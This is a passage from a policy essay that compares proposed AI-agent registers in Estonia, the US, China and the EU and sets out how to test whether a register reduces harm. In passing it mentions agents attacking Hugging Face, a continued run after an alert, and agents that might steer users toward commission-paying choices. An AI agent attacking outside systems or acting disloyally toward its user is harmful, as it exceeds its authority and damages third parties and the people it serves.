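But limited liability moves losses to victims. If an agent causes €1 million of damage and its operator's liability stops at a €100,000 bond, the victims bear the other €900,000, even if the operator is rich. The bond helps them only if the operator would otherwise have had less than €100,000 to pay them. Werbach attaches legal protections to standard registration, the middle tier, but requires the bond only for full registration. If those protections include the cap on liability, an operator could have the cap without setting any money aside. A stricter Delaware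 proposal, described in Fortune (2026), would offer a liability shield only within a supervised trial, with capital tied to liability and a way to shut the system down.

A blockchain is also poorly suited to a register that has to cancel entries. *ERC-8004*, a proposed standard for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain, is meant to give each agent a "censorship-resistant" identifier. That protects operators from an unfair registrar, but it would also make it harder for a fair registrar to cancel a fraudster's entry. A separate list of cancelled agents could solve this if services checked it and someone had the authority to add names. Even if a program pays out bonds automatically, someone still has to decide whether the agent really bought the wrong ticket.

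Criminals will not volunteer for any of the three tiers, and basic registration alone gives a victim very little. Full registration would be most useful for agents that handle large sums for companies with something to lose, if the bond reflects the damage such an agent could do before anyone stops it. At €1,500 a minute, a €50,000 bond covers about 33 minutes of damage by the gift-card agent.

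## Applying the test to the Estonian, American, Chinese and European schemes

Four government schemes are far enough along to judge. Estonia and the United States each have a bill, China has a technical standard, and the European Union has a law whose relevant duties it has postponed. The same five questions apply to each. Which harm should the scheme reduce? Which person or firm does a registry entry lead to? Who turns away an unregistered agent? What happens once somebody has identified an agent? Who pays for the scheme?

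### Estonia's second number for each person

On June 17, 2026, Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, backed a plan for "AI ID codes". The Estonian Government's announcement, *Prime Minister Michal* (2026), gives examples of what an owner could allow an agent to do, such as view data without changing it or make payments up to a fixed limit. Today people often have to give an assistant access to everything they can access themselves. Bloomberg's headline made the plan sound grander, describing Estonia as granting legal rights to bots. Gizmodo's *Estonia Is Giving AI Agents Personal Identification Codes* pointed out that it was unclear which agents the rules would cover and how the government would enforce them.

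In the personal essay *Built for Delegation*, Ilves (2026), a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, argues that the plan is remarkable for how modest it is. Every resident already has an 11-digit personal code, which banks, pharmacies, schools and state registers use to label their records. The code isn't secret, and knowing someone else's is useless without their ID card or phone app and the matching PIN.

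Estonians also use these codes to delegate. When an accountant files a company's taxes, she logs in as herself and uses rights that the company has granted her. The tax authority's system offers at least 191 permissions. Each grant records who gave it, who received it, what it covers and when it ends. Software can't receive a grant because it has no identifying code. A bookkeeping agent therefore logs in as its owner, and the tax authority can't tell the two apart.

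Ilves describes a solution in which the owner gets a second code, probably beginning with 9, in a separate register. This code would identify whatever software was acting for that person at the time, so someone could run dozens of agents in dozens of versions in one day without registering anything new. The traveller to Lisbon could grant the second code permission to spend €300, as a company grants permissions to its accountant.

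This avoids most of the trouble with identifying software. An entry leads to a living person whose identity the state has already checked, and copying an agent doesn't create another entry. But agents sharing a code are hard to tell apart. If a hacker takes over the traveller's shopping agent and the tax office blocks the code, her tax agent stops working too. Ilves would link individual agents and their permissions to the code, but this solves the problem only if services record which agent acted.

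### A narrower draft and 11 pages of criticism

The first version of the plan let people and companies register several agents, but by October only individuals could register, with one agent each, until the government has seen how the system works, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). That excludes a company with a bookkeeping agent, although Ilves uses bookkeeping to show why agents need a place in the system. The limit of one agent also fits badly with his description. If it means one code per person, it would hardly burden anyone, but if it means one piece of software, people will have to choose between their agents.

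Liina Vahtras, the minister for the economy and industry, argues for the code by pointing out that people already let agents read their email, check their bank balances and buy plane tickets, sometimes with the user's card details. The code would let authorities check whom an agent is acting for. Vahtras says its purpose is to help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, not to give agents identities of their own.

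Her argument works well for public services. If a tax return contains a serious error, it matters whether the taxpayer or the agent entered the figure. The argument works less well for the plane ticket, because a limit on the card would prevent more harm than a code, and a foreign airline has little reason to consult an Estonian register.

The sharpest criticism came from Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government. In 11 pages of comments, it called the draft incomplete and contradictory, and said it could be dangerous if ministers adopted it as written. Arne Ansper, its development manager, told the public broadcaster ERR that registration alone doesn't make an agent secure. He said the agent also needs a means of authentication and signing about as strong as an Estonian ID card.

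Estonians log in with their cards and apps nearly 500 million times a year, and a thief generally needs both the device and the PIN. An agent has to work while its owner is asleep, so its key will usually be stored on a computer or with a provider. If services accept that key for everything the owner may do, a thief who copies it no longer needs the card. Ansper, of Cybernetica, warns that weak agent security combined with broad permissions could make the whole system less secure. Cybernetica developed the technology behind Smart-ID, one of the login apps, so it has an interest in strong authentication, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. Narrow permissions would limit the damage, because a stolen key that can only read last year's tax return is much less dangerous than one that can sign a loan.

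The Estonian government gave other bodies only 12 days to respond to the draft, according to *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026), an article in the Russian-language business newspaper Деловые ведомости. No ministry had approved it by the deadline. Teige (2026) reports in *Estonia’s Code for AI* that the cabinet nevertheless approved a bill on November 12 that would amend the Public Information Act so that people can register an agent code. Parliament still has to vote on the bill, and Estonia elects a new parliament in March 2027.

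### Who would check the Estonian code

The agent code will do little until services check for it. The Estonian Information System Authority will work out how they should do so in a separate project, *Reason Reserve / Aruait*. The project will define how a public service can establish whom an agent represents and what it may do, and then test the method on one complete service process. It separates reading information, taking an action, and approving or signing something. Permission to look up a permit application, for example, shouldn't imply permission to submit one.

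The project has a budget of €1 million and runs until April 2028. If parliament acts quickly, Estonians could have agent codes a year before public services can check them. Until then, an agent without a code can presumably keep using its owner's login, so people lose nothing by not registering.

In the invented example used earlier to illustrate the formula, a register with 90% coverage avoided 6.8% of all harm by reducing honest mistakes. If only one mistake in ten involves an agent with a code, that figure drops to 0.8%. If services also enforce the spending limits attached to the code, and this doubles the effect of acting from 0.4 to 0.8, the figure is still only 1.5%. To raise coverage, the government would have to make the code worth having, perhaps by letting agents that use it file documents the tax office won't accept from undeclared agents.

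### The American bill makes registration a ticket to large platforms

Senator Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, on July 21, 2026, and it went to the Senate commerce committee. The bill builds on a discussion draft published on June 29, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026), which sets out the register clause by clause. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027.

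Senator Warner's draft bill is mainly a competition bill. The purpose stated in its first line is to promote competition and make it cheaper for consumers to switch services. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) gives the example of an Amazon shopper. She could use her own agent there instead of Amazon's assistant, Alexa, and if she did use Alexa, it would have to serve her interests rather than Amazon's. Large platforms would have to build an interface for outside agents and admit them on fair terms. In return, the agents' providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency.

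The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* gives one example of the harm that registration should prevent. It mentions malicious apps that pose as helpful tools, such as the quiz through which the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on millions of Facebook users. The quiz is a poor example because Facebook knew who had built it and had allowed it on the platform. There was no enforced limit on what the developer did with the data. The draft does contain such a limit. An agent may use personal data only to provide the service the user asked for, and may not sell it or use it for advertising.

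Most of the agent's other duties also protect the user. It must follow the user's directions, take reasonable care, avoid foreseeable harm to the user and never benefit at the user's expense. Providers can't disclaim these duties in their terms of service. The Lisbon agent needs the traveller's express permission to hire a hotel agent from another company, and the hotel agent takes on the same duties.

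A hotel that receives 400 mistaken bookings gets no comparable protection. The agent must keep real-time records of its actions, but the draft gives only the user access to them, and the user may tell the agent to delete them. A fraudster with a registered agent could have it destroy the evidence. The FTC could demand whatever records remained, but its demand would probably come too late.

The draft mentions harm to others but leaves it to a working group of federal agencies, which would develop proposals to protect businesses and the government from agents that act because of "fraud, misuse, or genuine mistake". Many people who want agents registered are worried about these harms.

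### Admission first, checks later

Under the draft, the FTC may let providers register by declaring that they meet the terms (self-attestation). The FTC or a private certifier then has 180 days to evaluate the registration. If a provider counts as registered from the day it files, as the wording seems to allow, a fraudster could operate for nearly six months before anyone checks. The draft doesn't require proof of the provider's identity, although the FTC could add that in its regulations.

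People who run an agent only for themselves also count as providers, so the traveller with a free model on a laptop would have to register with the FTC before the agent could use a large platform's interface. If a million people registered and each evaluation took half an hour, about as long as banks in the GAO audit needed to check a new personal customer, the FTC would need roughly 280 people working full-time for a year. It could avoid this by barely looking at small entries, but then the register would contain many names that nobody had checked.

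Private certification bodies could take over some of the work. A certificate would create a "rebuttable presumption" that an agent's provider complies with its duties, so anyone who accused the provider of breaking them would have to rebut it with evidence. The draft rules out a certifier that gets most of its revenue from a single provider or platform. But one that earned 45% from each of two competing providers would qualify, and both would be paying it in the hope of passing. American phone carriers have the same conflict of interest when they grade their own customers' calls. The FTC could reduce the problem by testing a sample of certified agents itself and dropping certifiers whose customers' agents often fail.

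### Who may refuse, and who has to explain

The access rules cover only platforms with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States, so a European airline selling the Lisbon ticket would probably fall outside them. Under the draft, a provider breaks the rules if its agent uses the interface without registration, but the platform "may" refuse the agent and commits no offence by letting it in. This is weaker than the description by Warner's staff, who write that only registered agents will be able to use the large platforms.

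Turning away a registered agent takes more effort. If a platform refuses one on privacy or security grounds, it must give the provider its reasons and file a public report with the FTC. The provider gets time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days, and the platform can keep the agent out in the meantime. The provider can also appeal to the FTC, which may overrule an arbitrary decision.

These rules are the best part of the draft. Platforms will be tempted to drop small developers' agents as banks drop small customers, and the draft gives those developers reasons, a deadline and an appeal. But the rules might also lead a platform to admit a doubtful agent to avoid the paperwork. The fraud clause makes this worse, since it allows a platform to exclude an agent that "repeatedly" facilitates fraud, which suggests that one theft isn't enough. A platform could still act on a first theft if the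 agent had also broken its security standards.

Platforms may charge reasonable fees to agents that use the interface heavily, such as one that checks a price thousands of times an hour. The fees must be proportionate to the platform's costs and risks, and providers can ask the FTC to review them. Providers may in turn charge their users, who would probably pay for much of the system.

### Removing a provider from the register

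The FTC could remove providers that break the rules, but the draft is unclear about how bad their conduct has to be. One clause allows removal after an agent has violated its duties, apparently even once. Another makes the provider responsible for its agents when there is a pattern of violations. The regulations would have to settle this.

Another problem with removal is that it applies to the whole company. The FTC would be reluctant to shut out all the agents of a provider with ten million users because one shopping agent was faulty. The draft has no intermediate step, such as suspending the faulty version for a day. Fines may be a better deterrent. The draft counts each affected user as a separate violation, so a provider whose agent bought the wrong ticket for 20,000 travellers would have committed 20,000 violations. At a hypothetical $1,000 each, the fine would be $20 million.

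### Loyalty that is hard to prove

Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, published her critique on July 13, when only the discussion draft existed. Warner introduced the bill eight days later. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it kept the duties of loyalty and the FTC register, so her main objections still apply.

She doubts that anyone can yet verify an agent's loyalty. Agents don't reliably explain their actions, and when several interact, it may be impossible to trace a bad result to the one responsible. People also have conflicting wishes that they don't spell out, so an honest mistake about what someone wanted can look just like favouritism.

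Suppose the Lisbon agent books a €280 flight at noon instead of a €260 flight at six in the morning, and its provider earns a commission on the noon flight. Warner's staff would allow such commissions as long as the agent doesn't put its own interests ahead of the user's. Many travellers would pay €20 to sleep longer, so this booking alone doesn't prove disloyalty. But if, in 10,000 similar cases, the agent chose the airline that pays commission 70% of the time and agents without commissions chose it 50% of the time, the FTC would have good grounds to investigate. The records the bill requires could therefore reveal some disloyalty even if nobody understood the agent's reasoning. Goodman herself doesn't think the missing technology is fatal, provided government has the capacity to push its development.

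Goodman's worry about the FTC is harder to answer. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the commissioners of independent agencies. She thinks the registration requirement in particular may depend on the FTC being more independent than it now is. If a register determines which companies' agents can reach the largest American platforms, it would give a president considerable power over those companies. Courts could review a company's unfair removal from the register, but a small provider might run out of money first.

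### What the American bill leaves out

If the Lisbon agent bought the €900 seat through a registered interface, the FTC could punish the agent's provider for ignoring the traveller's directions. The traveller could complain to the FTC, but the bill doesn't settle who bears the €600 loss. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill also doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user, so the airline wouldn't know whether the sale was valid.

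The bill also doesn't cover agents that work in a user's own browser, so a provider could still avoid the register and the fees. Registered agents would get a stable interface and some protection from exclusion. These benefits should be enough to attract large, honest providers, but scammers don't need them.

Warner's separate bill, the Secure AI Development Act, comes closer to providing what was missing when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), it would require a secure testing environment for the most advanced models before their release. It would also set up a voluntary reporting system for AI incidents, modelled on the one in aviation. Voluntary reporting is a weakness, given how long OpenAI took to tell Australia about the Medicare breach.

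The strongest defence of the AI AGENT Act is that it could increase competition. Goodman compares it to the rule that lets people keep their phone number when they change carriers, and to Carterfone, a 1968 decision that made American telephone monopolies let customers connect their own devices. Both gave customers more choice. She also warns that the EU has struggled to enforce similar duties against Apple and Meta. If Congress could enforce such duties, people might get agents that aren't secretly working for a shop, which would be a benefit even if the register never helped catch a criminal.

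### China's standard for connecting agents

China's market regulator released the country's first national standard for connecting AI agents on June 26, 2026. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026), which relies on the state broadcaster CCTV, describes seven parts, ranging from the overall architecture to identity codes and the use of tools. The standard aims to provide a unified way to manage the identities of all agents. CCTV emphasised secure interaction between different systems and lower costs for companies, which could build with standard components and bring products to market sooner.

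If the Lisbon agent and the hotel agent come from different companies, they need a common format before either can check the other's identity. A common format also lets one service read another's list of cancelled agents. Any country that wants to register agents will need something like this, including countries with very different views of privacy.

Companies may be free to ignore the format. Some Chinese national standards are mandatory and others are only recommended, and Cao calls this one a guideline. It could still become compulsory in practice if a few of China's largest platforms admitted only agents with a standard code. Even then, the codes' value to a fraud victim would depend on rules a technical format can't supply, such as who is responsible for each code, who can cancel it and who pays compensation.

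A single identity system would also make surveillance easier, particularly in China, which already requires real names for phone numbers and many internet accounts. If agent codes were linked to those accounts, the police could quickly trace a scam agent to its user, and could do the same with an agent that helped someone criticise the government.

### The European register lists systems, not agents

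The EU's AI Act sets up a public database of "high-risk" AI systems, mostly those used in sensitive decisions about people, such as screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness or helping to decide who gets public benefits. The Lisbon agent isn't on the list, because buying plane tickets isn't a high-risk use. An agent that sorted job applications would be on it, but the law would treat it like any other software that does the same job.

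Article 49 of the Act requires the provider to register itself and the system before putting the system on the market. The entry gives contact details and the system's purpose. It identifies a product, so it can't show which running copy rejected a particular applicant. Public authorities that use such systems also have to register their use, but private employers generally don't. Systems for policing, migration and border control go into a section the public can't see, and those for critical infrastructure go into national registers.

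Under Article 26 of the European law, a public authority must not use a high-risk system if it plans to use it and finds that it is missing from the database. No other scheme here tells a gatekeeper so clearly when to refuse, although this rule binds only public bodies. A provider that fails to register can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The database itself has little to do with stopping faulty systems, which the Act handles through separate rules on correcting or withdrawing dangerous systems and on reporting serious incidents, generally within 15 days.

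These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as December 2, 2027 for the categories that have to register, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices. There can't yet be any evidence, therefore, about whether Europe's register works.

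Providers and public authorities will pay most of the cost of registering, while anyone can search the public part of the database for free. The database could help a journalist learn which cities use software to check benefit claims, or help a claimant ask better questions about a decision. That is a reasonable purpose for a public register, but it is quite different from tracing an agent that empties bank accounts.

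### The four schemes compared

| Question | Estonia | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which harm? | Agents with too much access, and confusion about who acted | Disloyal agents, and platforms that exclude rivals | Insecure connections between agents | Undisclosed AI in decisions about people |
| Who is behind the entry? | A person whose identity the state has checked | A provider, possibly on its own word | Not something a format can settle | The provider, and public bodies that use the system |
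| Who refuses the unregistered? | Nobody until services start checking | Large platforms, if they choose | Companies that insist on the code | Public bodies |
| What follows identification? | Limits on the agent, if services enforce them | Fines, or removal of the whole provider | Depends on other rules | Fines, with separate rules for withdrawing systems |
| Who pays? | The state at first, then services that check | Providers, platforms and probably users | Companies that adapt their software | Providers and public bodies |

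Estonia has the most promising design. Its register entries lead to real people, and the permissions could prevent mistakes instead of just recording them. Ilves is right that this is a modest extension of something Estonians already do, but Cybernetica's objection is serious enough to justify a delay. Parliament should require authentication strong enough for what each agent may do, and should not open the register until at least one important service, such as the tax authority, is ready to check the codes. Companies could join soon afterwards, since they already delegate more than most individuals do.

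The American bill may be worth passing for the sake of competition, but its register, as drafted, would add little safety. The FTC should verify a provider's identity before its agents get access, and users shouldn't be able to delete records during a dispute over a transaction. People who run an agent only for themselves could be exempt up to a spending limit. Congress also needs to decide who refunds the traveller, because a fine paid to the government doesn't replace the €600.

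China's standard could make later controls easier to build, but it is too early to call it a control on agents. A government that wanted to copy it would first have to decide who may connect a code to a person.

The EU's database should be judged by whether people use it to learn which systems affect them. The EU also bans public bodies from using unregistered systems, a rule worth copying. Estonia, for example, could bar its ministries from deploying their own agents without registering them.

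## Measuring whether a register works

FATF began rating countries' results separately from their laws in 2013, 24 years after it was founded. Its third round of inspections had mainly checked whether the right laws existed. The fourth round added the 11 outcomes, as Boguslavska (2025) explains in *Basel AML Index 2025*, a ranking of countries by money-laundering risk. A government that registers agents can avoid a similar delay by planning the evaluation before it opens the register.

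### Good laws and weaker results

FATF (2022) compared ratings of 120 countries' laws with ratings of the results. It found the laws satisfactory in 76% of cases and the results satisfactory in 21%. On company ownership, the figures were 52% and 9%. FATF complained that many countries still took a "tick box" approach to passing laws.

This comparison probably exaggerates the gap. FATF raised a country's legal ratings if the country fixed its laws after the inspection, but the ratings for results still date from the inspection. For the recommendation on assessing risk, these updates raised the share of countries with satisfactory laws from just over half to 75%.

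The fifth round allows a fairer comparison because all of a country's ratings come from one inspection. The table uses FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings* (2026) to count the ratings in the top two grades for the first seven countries.

| Country | Satisfactory laws (of 40) | Satisfactory outcomes (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 39 | 3 |
| Belgium | 33 | 2 |
| Italy | 36 | 8 |
| Latvia | 39 | 10 |
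| Malaysia | 40 | 6 |
| Serbia | 36 | 7 |
| Singapore | 38 | 7 |

Overall, 93% of the legal ratings are satisfactory, compared with 56% of the ratings for outcomes. A country's legal score is a poor guide to its results. Austria and Latvia have the same legal score, but Latvia has ten satisfactory outcomes and Austria has three. (Different bodies inspected them, so stricter marking may explain part of the difference.)

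Countries also prepare for inspections. In a sample of 59, nearly two-thirds had finished their risk assessments in the year before the inspectors arrived. When a country later leaves FATF's list for increased monitoring, FATF doesn't rate its results again. The Basel Institute on Governance, which publishes the index, assumes that the results have become at least moderate. Boguslavska gives the example of a Caribbean jurisdiction that had the lowest score on six outcomes and now counts as moderate on all six.

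The outcomes FATF assesses still don't measure crime directly. Experts judge, for example, whether a country prosecutes launderers and confiscates their money, but they don't measure whether fraud has fallen. An agent register needs figures that track the amount of fraud.

### Registrations and losses

Activity measures count what the register's staff and users do, such as registering agents, filing reports and cancelling entries, while outcome measures count what happens to the people the register is meant to protect. Singapore has published both for its register of organisations that send text messages under a name, such as a bank's, instead of a number.

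IMDA, Singapore's communications regulator, reports that the number of registered organisations rose from 198 in October 2022 to nearly 4,000 in December 2023. Registration became compulsory in January 2023, so the increase mostly shows that companies obeyed the law. The number of scam cases that used text messages is a more informative measure, and it fell by 70% in the three months after registration became compulsory.

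Text-message scams had earlier fallen by 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022, according to IMDA, which credited the voluntary register that opened in March 2022. But IMDA (2022) also said it had hurried to set up that register because these scams were surging, and numbers that start at a peak tend to fall anyway. Phone companies also began scanning texts for scams in 2022.

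Scams as a whole kept increasing, from 13,576 cases in the first half of 2022 to 22,853 in the first half of 2023, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). Text messages accounted for around 8% of cases in 2022, or roughly 1,100 in half a year. Even if all of those scams had moved to another channel, they would explain just 12% of the increase. The register may well have worked, but it covered too few scams to affect the total.

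Some scammers changed channels. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs' *Additional Measures Targeted at Government Officials Impersonation Scams and Phishing Scams* describes a shift to fake advertisements on social media, and in 2026 the police were still seeing fake courier messages on Apple's iMessage. Total cases fell by 14.4% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, but Singapore had so many measures in force by then that the fall can't be attributed to any one of them.

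For an agent register, five outcome measures would be especially useful.

| Measure | How to collect it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Losses per thousand agent transactions | Refund and fraud records from payment networks | One huge theft can dominate a year's figures |
| Time from an incident to reaching a responsible person | Record when someone who can stop the agent first replies | The average looks too good if it omits cases where nobody replied |
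| Time to revocation | Cancel a test agent and see when services refuse it | The test may include only services that check the register |
| Share of test agents with false details that the register accepts | Undercover applications | Criminals may have better forgeries than the testers |
| Share of legitimate applicants refused | Follow a random sample of applicants | People who give up halfway don't appear as refusals |

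An authority should publish how often it rejects false applications together with how often it refuses honest applicants, because it could get a perfect result on the first measure by rejecting everyone, or on the second by accepting everyone without checks.

### Danish web shops and Chinese spam

Denmark's register of .dk web addresses has published some of the most impressive results. In November 2017, an analysis found 3,075 probable scam web shops, or 6.73% of all active .dk shops, according to *Significantly fewer scam web shops in the .dk zone*, an announcement by DIFO, the organisation responsible for the register. The register then tightened its identity checks and closed the addresses of owners who couldn't or wouldn't identify themselves. By March 2018, 475 suspected shops remained. DIFO's *More than 3000 suspected scam web shops closed down* reports that stricter checks on foreign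 customers later reduced this to about 50, or 0.12% of .dk shops.

DIFO counted suspected scams rather than completed checks, and it had a baseline and repeated the analysis. But it commissioned the analysis itself and had no comparison group. The figures also cover only .dk addresses, so they can't show whether the fake shops reopened under .com.

In *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention*, Liu, Levchenko and colleagues (2011) studied what happened after the Chinese registry began to require paper documents for .cn addresses in December 2009. Within days, spammers almost stopped registering .cn addresses. By mid-January, they were registering Russian .ru addresses as fast as they had once registered .cn ones. The total volume of spam had not changed, so counting only .cn registrations would have made the rule look far more effective than it was.

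Spammers had stockpiled .cn addresses and kept using them for about six weeks, so a trial of a register has to last long enough for old registrations to run out. The lowest price of a .cn address also rose, from one yuan during an earlier promotion to 69 yuan (about $10), so we can't tell whether the document requirement or the price drove spammers away. A government shouldn't introduce an identity check and a new fee at the same time if it wants to know which one works.

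### A trial in five steps

Suppose a government wants shopping and booking platforms to refuse unregistered agents.

1. **Record a baseline.** For a year before the launch, the platforms report refunds, fraud losses and complaints in a common format. The evaluators choose one main measure and publish it, so that nobody can later pick whichever measure improved.
2. **Draw lots for the starting dates.** Half the platforms start refusing unregistered agents in the first year and the rest a year later. If platforms chose their own dates, the best-run ones might go first and make the register look good.
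3. **Count all the harm on each platform.** This includes harm from unregistered agents and agents that pose as customers. A register makes incidents easier to trace, so recorded incidents may rise even while harm falls. Refund records and surveys of randomly chosen customers are less likely to have this problem.
4. **Send test applications.** As in the shell-company experiment, testers apply under false details. The head of the authority consents, but the staff and companies that process applications don't know which ones are tests. Volunteers with real but unusual papers, such as refugees and foreign students, apply too.
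5. **Look for displacement.** The evaluators also track smaller platforms, undeclared agents in ordinary browsers, and scams by phone and text.

Step 4 is cheap enough to repeat every year. If the register accepts 30 of 300 false applications, the true acceptance rate is probably between 7% and 13%. If it accepts none, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

Displacement can badly distort the comparison in step 2. Suppose each group of platforms starts with 100 incidents, and 25 of them move from the platforms that check to those that don't yet. The first group then has 75 incidents and the second has 125, so the register appears to have cut incidents by 40%, although the total is still 200. The evaluators should therefore publish the total for all channels alongside the difference between the groups. The study of FATF's staggered country evaluations has the same problem.

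### How many agents a trial needs

Suppose 2.0% of agents cause an incident each year, and the government hopes that registration will reduce this to 1.5%. The standard formula for the number of agents in each group is

agents per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the rate without registration and p₂ the rate with it. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, meaning that a useless register would produce an apparent effect in only one trial in 20. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the fall if it is real. With these rates:

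- (1.96 + 0.84)² = 7.84
- 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.015 × 0.985 = 0.034375
- (0.02 − 0.015)² = 0.000025
- 7.84 × 0.034375 ÷ 0.000025 ≈ 10,800

The trial needs about 10,800 agents in each group, or 21,600 altogether. At that size, the expected result is 216 agents with incidents in one group and 162 in the other. A pilot with 1,000 agents per group would have about a 13% chance of detecting the same improvement. Even if such a pilot showed no difference, the register might still have halved incidents.

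The formula is valid only if incidents are independent, but agents on the same platform share its security and its bugs. To correct for this, statisticians multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of agents per platform and ρ is the correlation between agents on the same platform. With 1,080 agents per platform and a ρ of 0.001, the multiplier is 2.08. Each group then needs about 22,500 agents on 21 platforms, instead of 10,800 on ten.

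Adding more agents on the same ten platforms wouldn't solve the problem, because with this ρ they could never provide more information than 10,000 independent agents (10 ÷ 0.001). A small country without 42 suitable platforms could instead draw lots among operators on each platform, so that a platform's faults affect both groups equally. This works for honest mistakes but less well for crime, because a scammer could pose as an operator whose starting date hasn't come.

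### Harms that are too rare to test

A trial of this kind can't show whether a register prevents catastrophes. If one agent in 100,000 causes a severe incident each year and registration reduces that rate by a quarter, the trial would need about 22 million agents in each group, by the same formula. Even that might be too few, because severe incidents are often linked, as when a faulty update affects thousands of agents at once.

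For these harms, the authority can run drills and investigate every real case. It could ask 100 operators without warning, some of them at night, to stop an agent within ten minutes. If 30 fail, nobody should rely on the register in an emergency. If all 100 succeed, the drill shows that one necessary part of the register works, but not that the register prevents severe harm. The drill should test whether someone stops the agent, not only whether they can identify it. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff traced an alert to their own agents but let the run continue.

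### Rules to fix before the results arrive

An authority with staff, a budget and a million entries will find reasons to keep the register running, so it should commit to how it will respond to the results before it sees them. The thresholds below are suggestions, and a government could reasonably choose others.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The trial rules out a benefit large enough to cover the costs | Compulsory registration ends |
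| The result is unclear | The trial continues once, with more platforms, and the register doesn't expand |
| Total losses fall by more than the register costs, after counting displacement | Registration extends to another sector |
| A registrar accepts more than 5% of false applications | It stops enrolling agents until it passes a new test |
| The register refuses more than 2% of legitimate applicants | The authority adds another way to prove identity |
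| Services keep accepting a cancelled agent for more than five minutes | They must check the register live before large purchases |

The first rule needs a large trial. If 2.0% of agents had incidents in each of two groups of 10,800, the margin of error would be about 0.4 percentage points, small enough to rule out the hoped-for fall of 0.5 points. With 1,000 agents per group, the margin would be about 1.2 points, too wide to rule out that fall, so ending the register on that evidence would be a mistake.

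The evaluators should also decide in advance when they will judge the main result. If they check five times during the trial and stop at the first positive finding, the risk of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%. They can plan early checks if they use statistical methods that require stronger evidence at each one. A serious leak of users' data should still suspend the register at once.

An independent body, such as a national audit office, should run the evaluation and publish the results even if they are embarrassing. GSMA's *Mandatory Registration of Prepaid SIM Users* (2013) advises governments to assess the full impact of a proposed SIM card register, including its costs. Assessing a register before launch is sensible, but it can only predict the benefits.

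Mexico repealed its SIM card register because of what it found when it reviewed the results. Colombia began registering phones' serial numbers in 2011 to reduce theft, but a report by the Colombian digital-rights group Karisma (2020) devoted a chapter to the scheme's lack of monitoring and evaluation.

An expiry date would force a government to consider whether the register works. The law could end compulsory registration after four years unless parliament votes to renew it, and require the evaluators to publish their results six months before the vote. That leaves a year for the baseline, two for the staggered launch and six months for the analysis. If the platforms aren't ready on time, parliament could extend the deadline once, for no longer than the delay. Without that limit, a government could keep the register going indefinitely by never finishing the trial.
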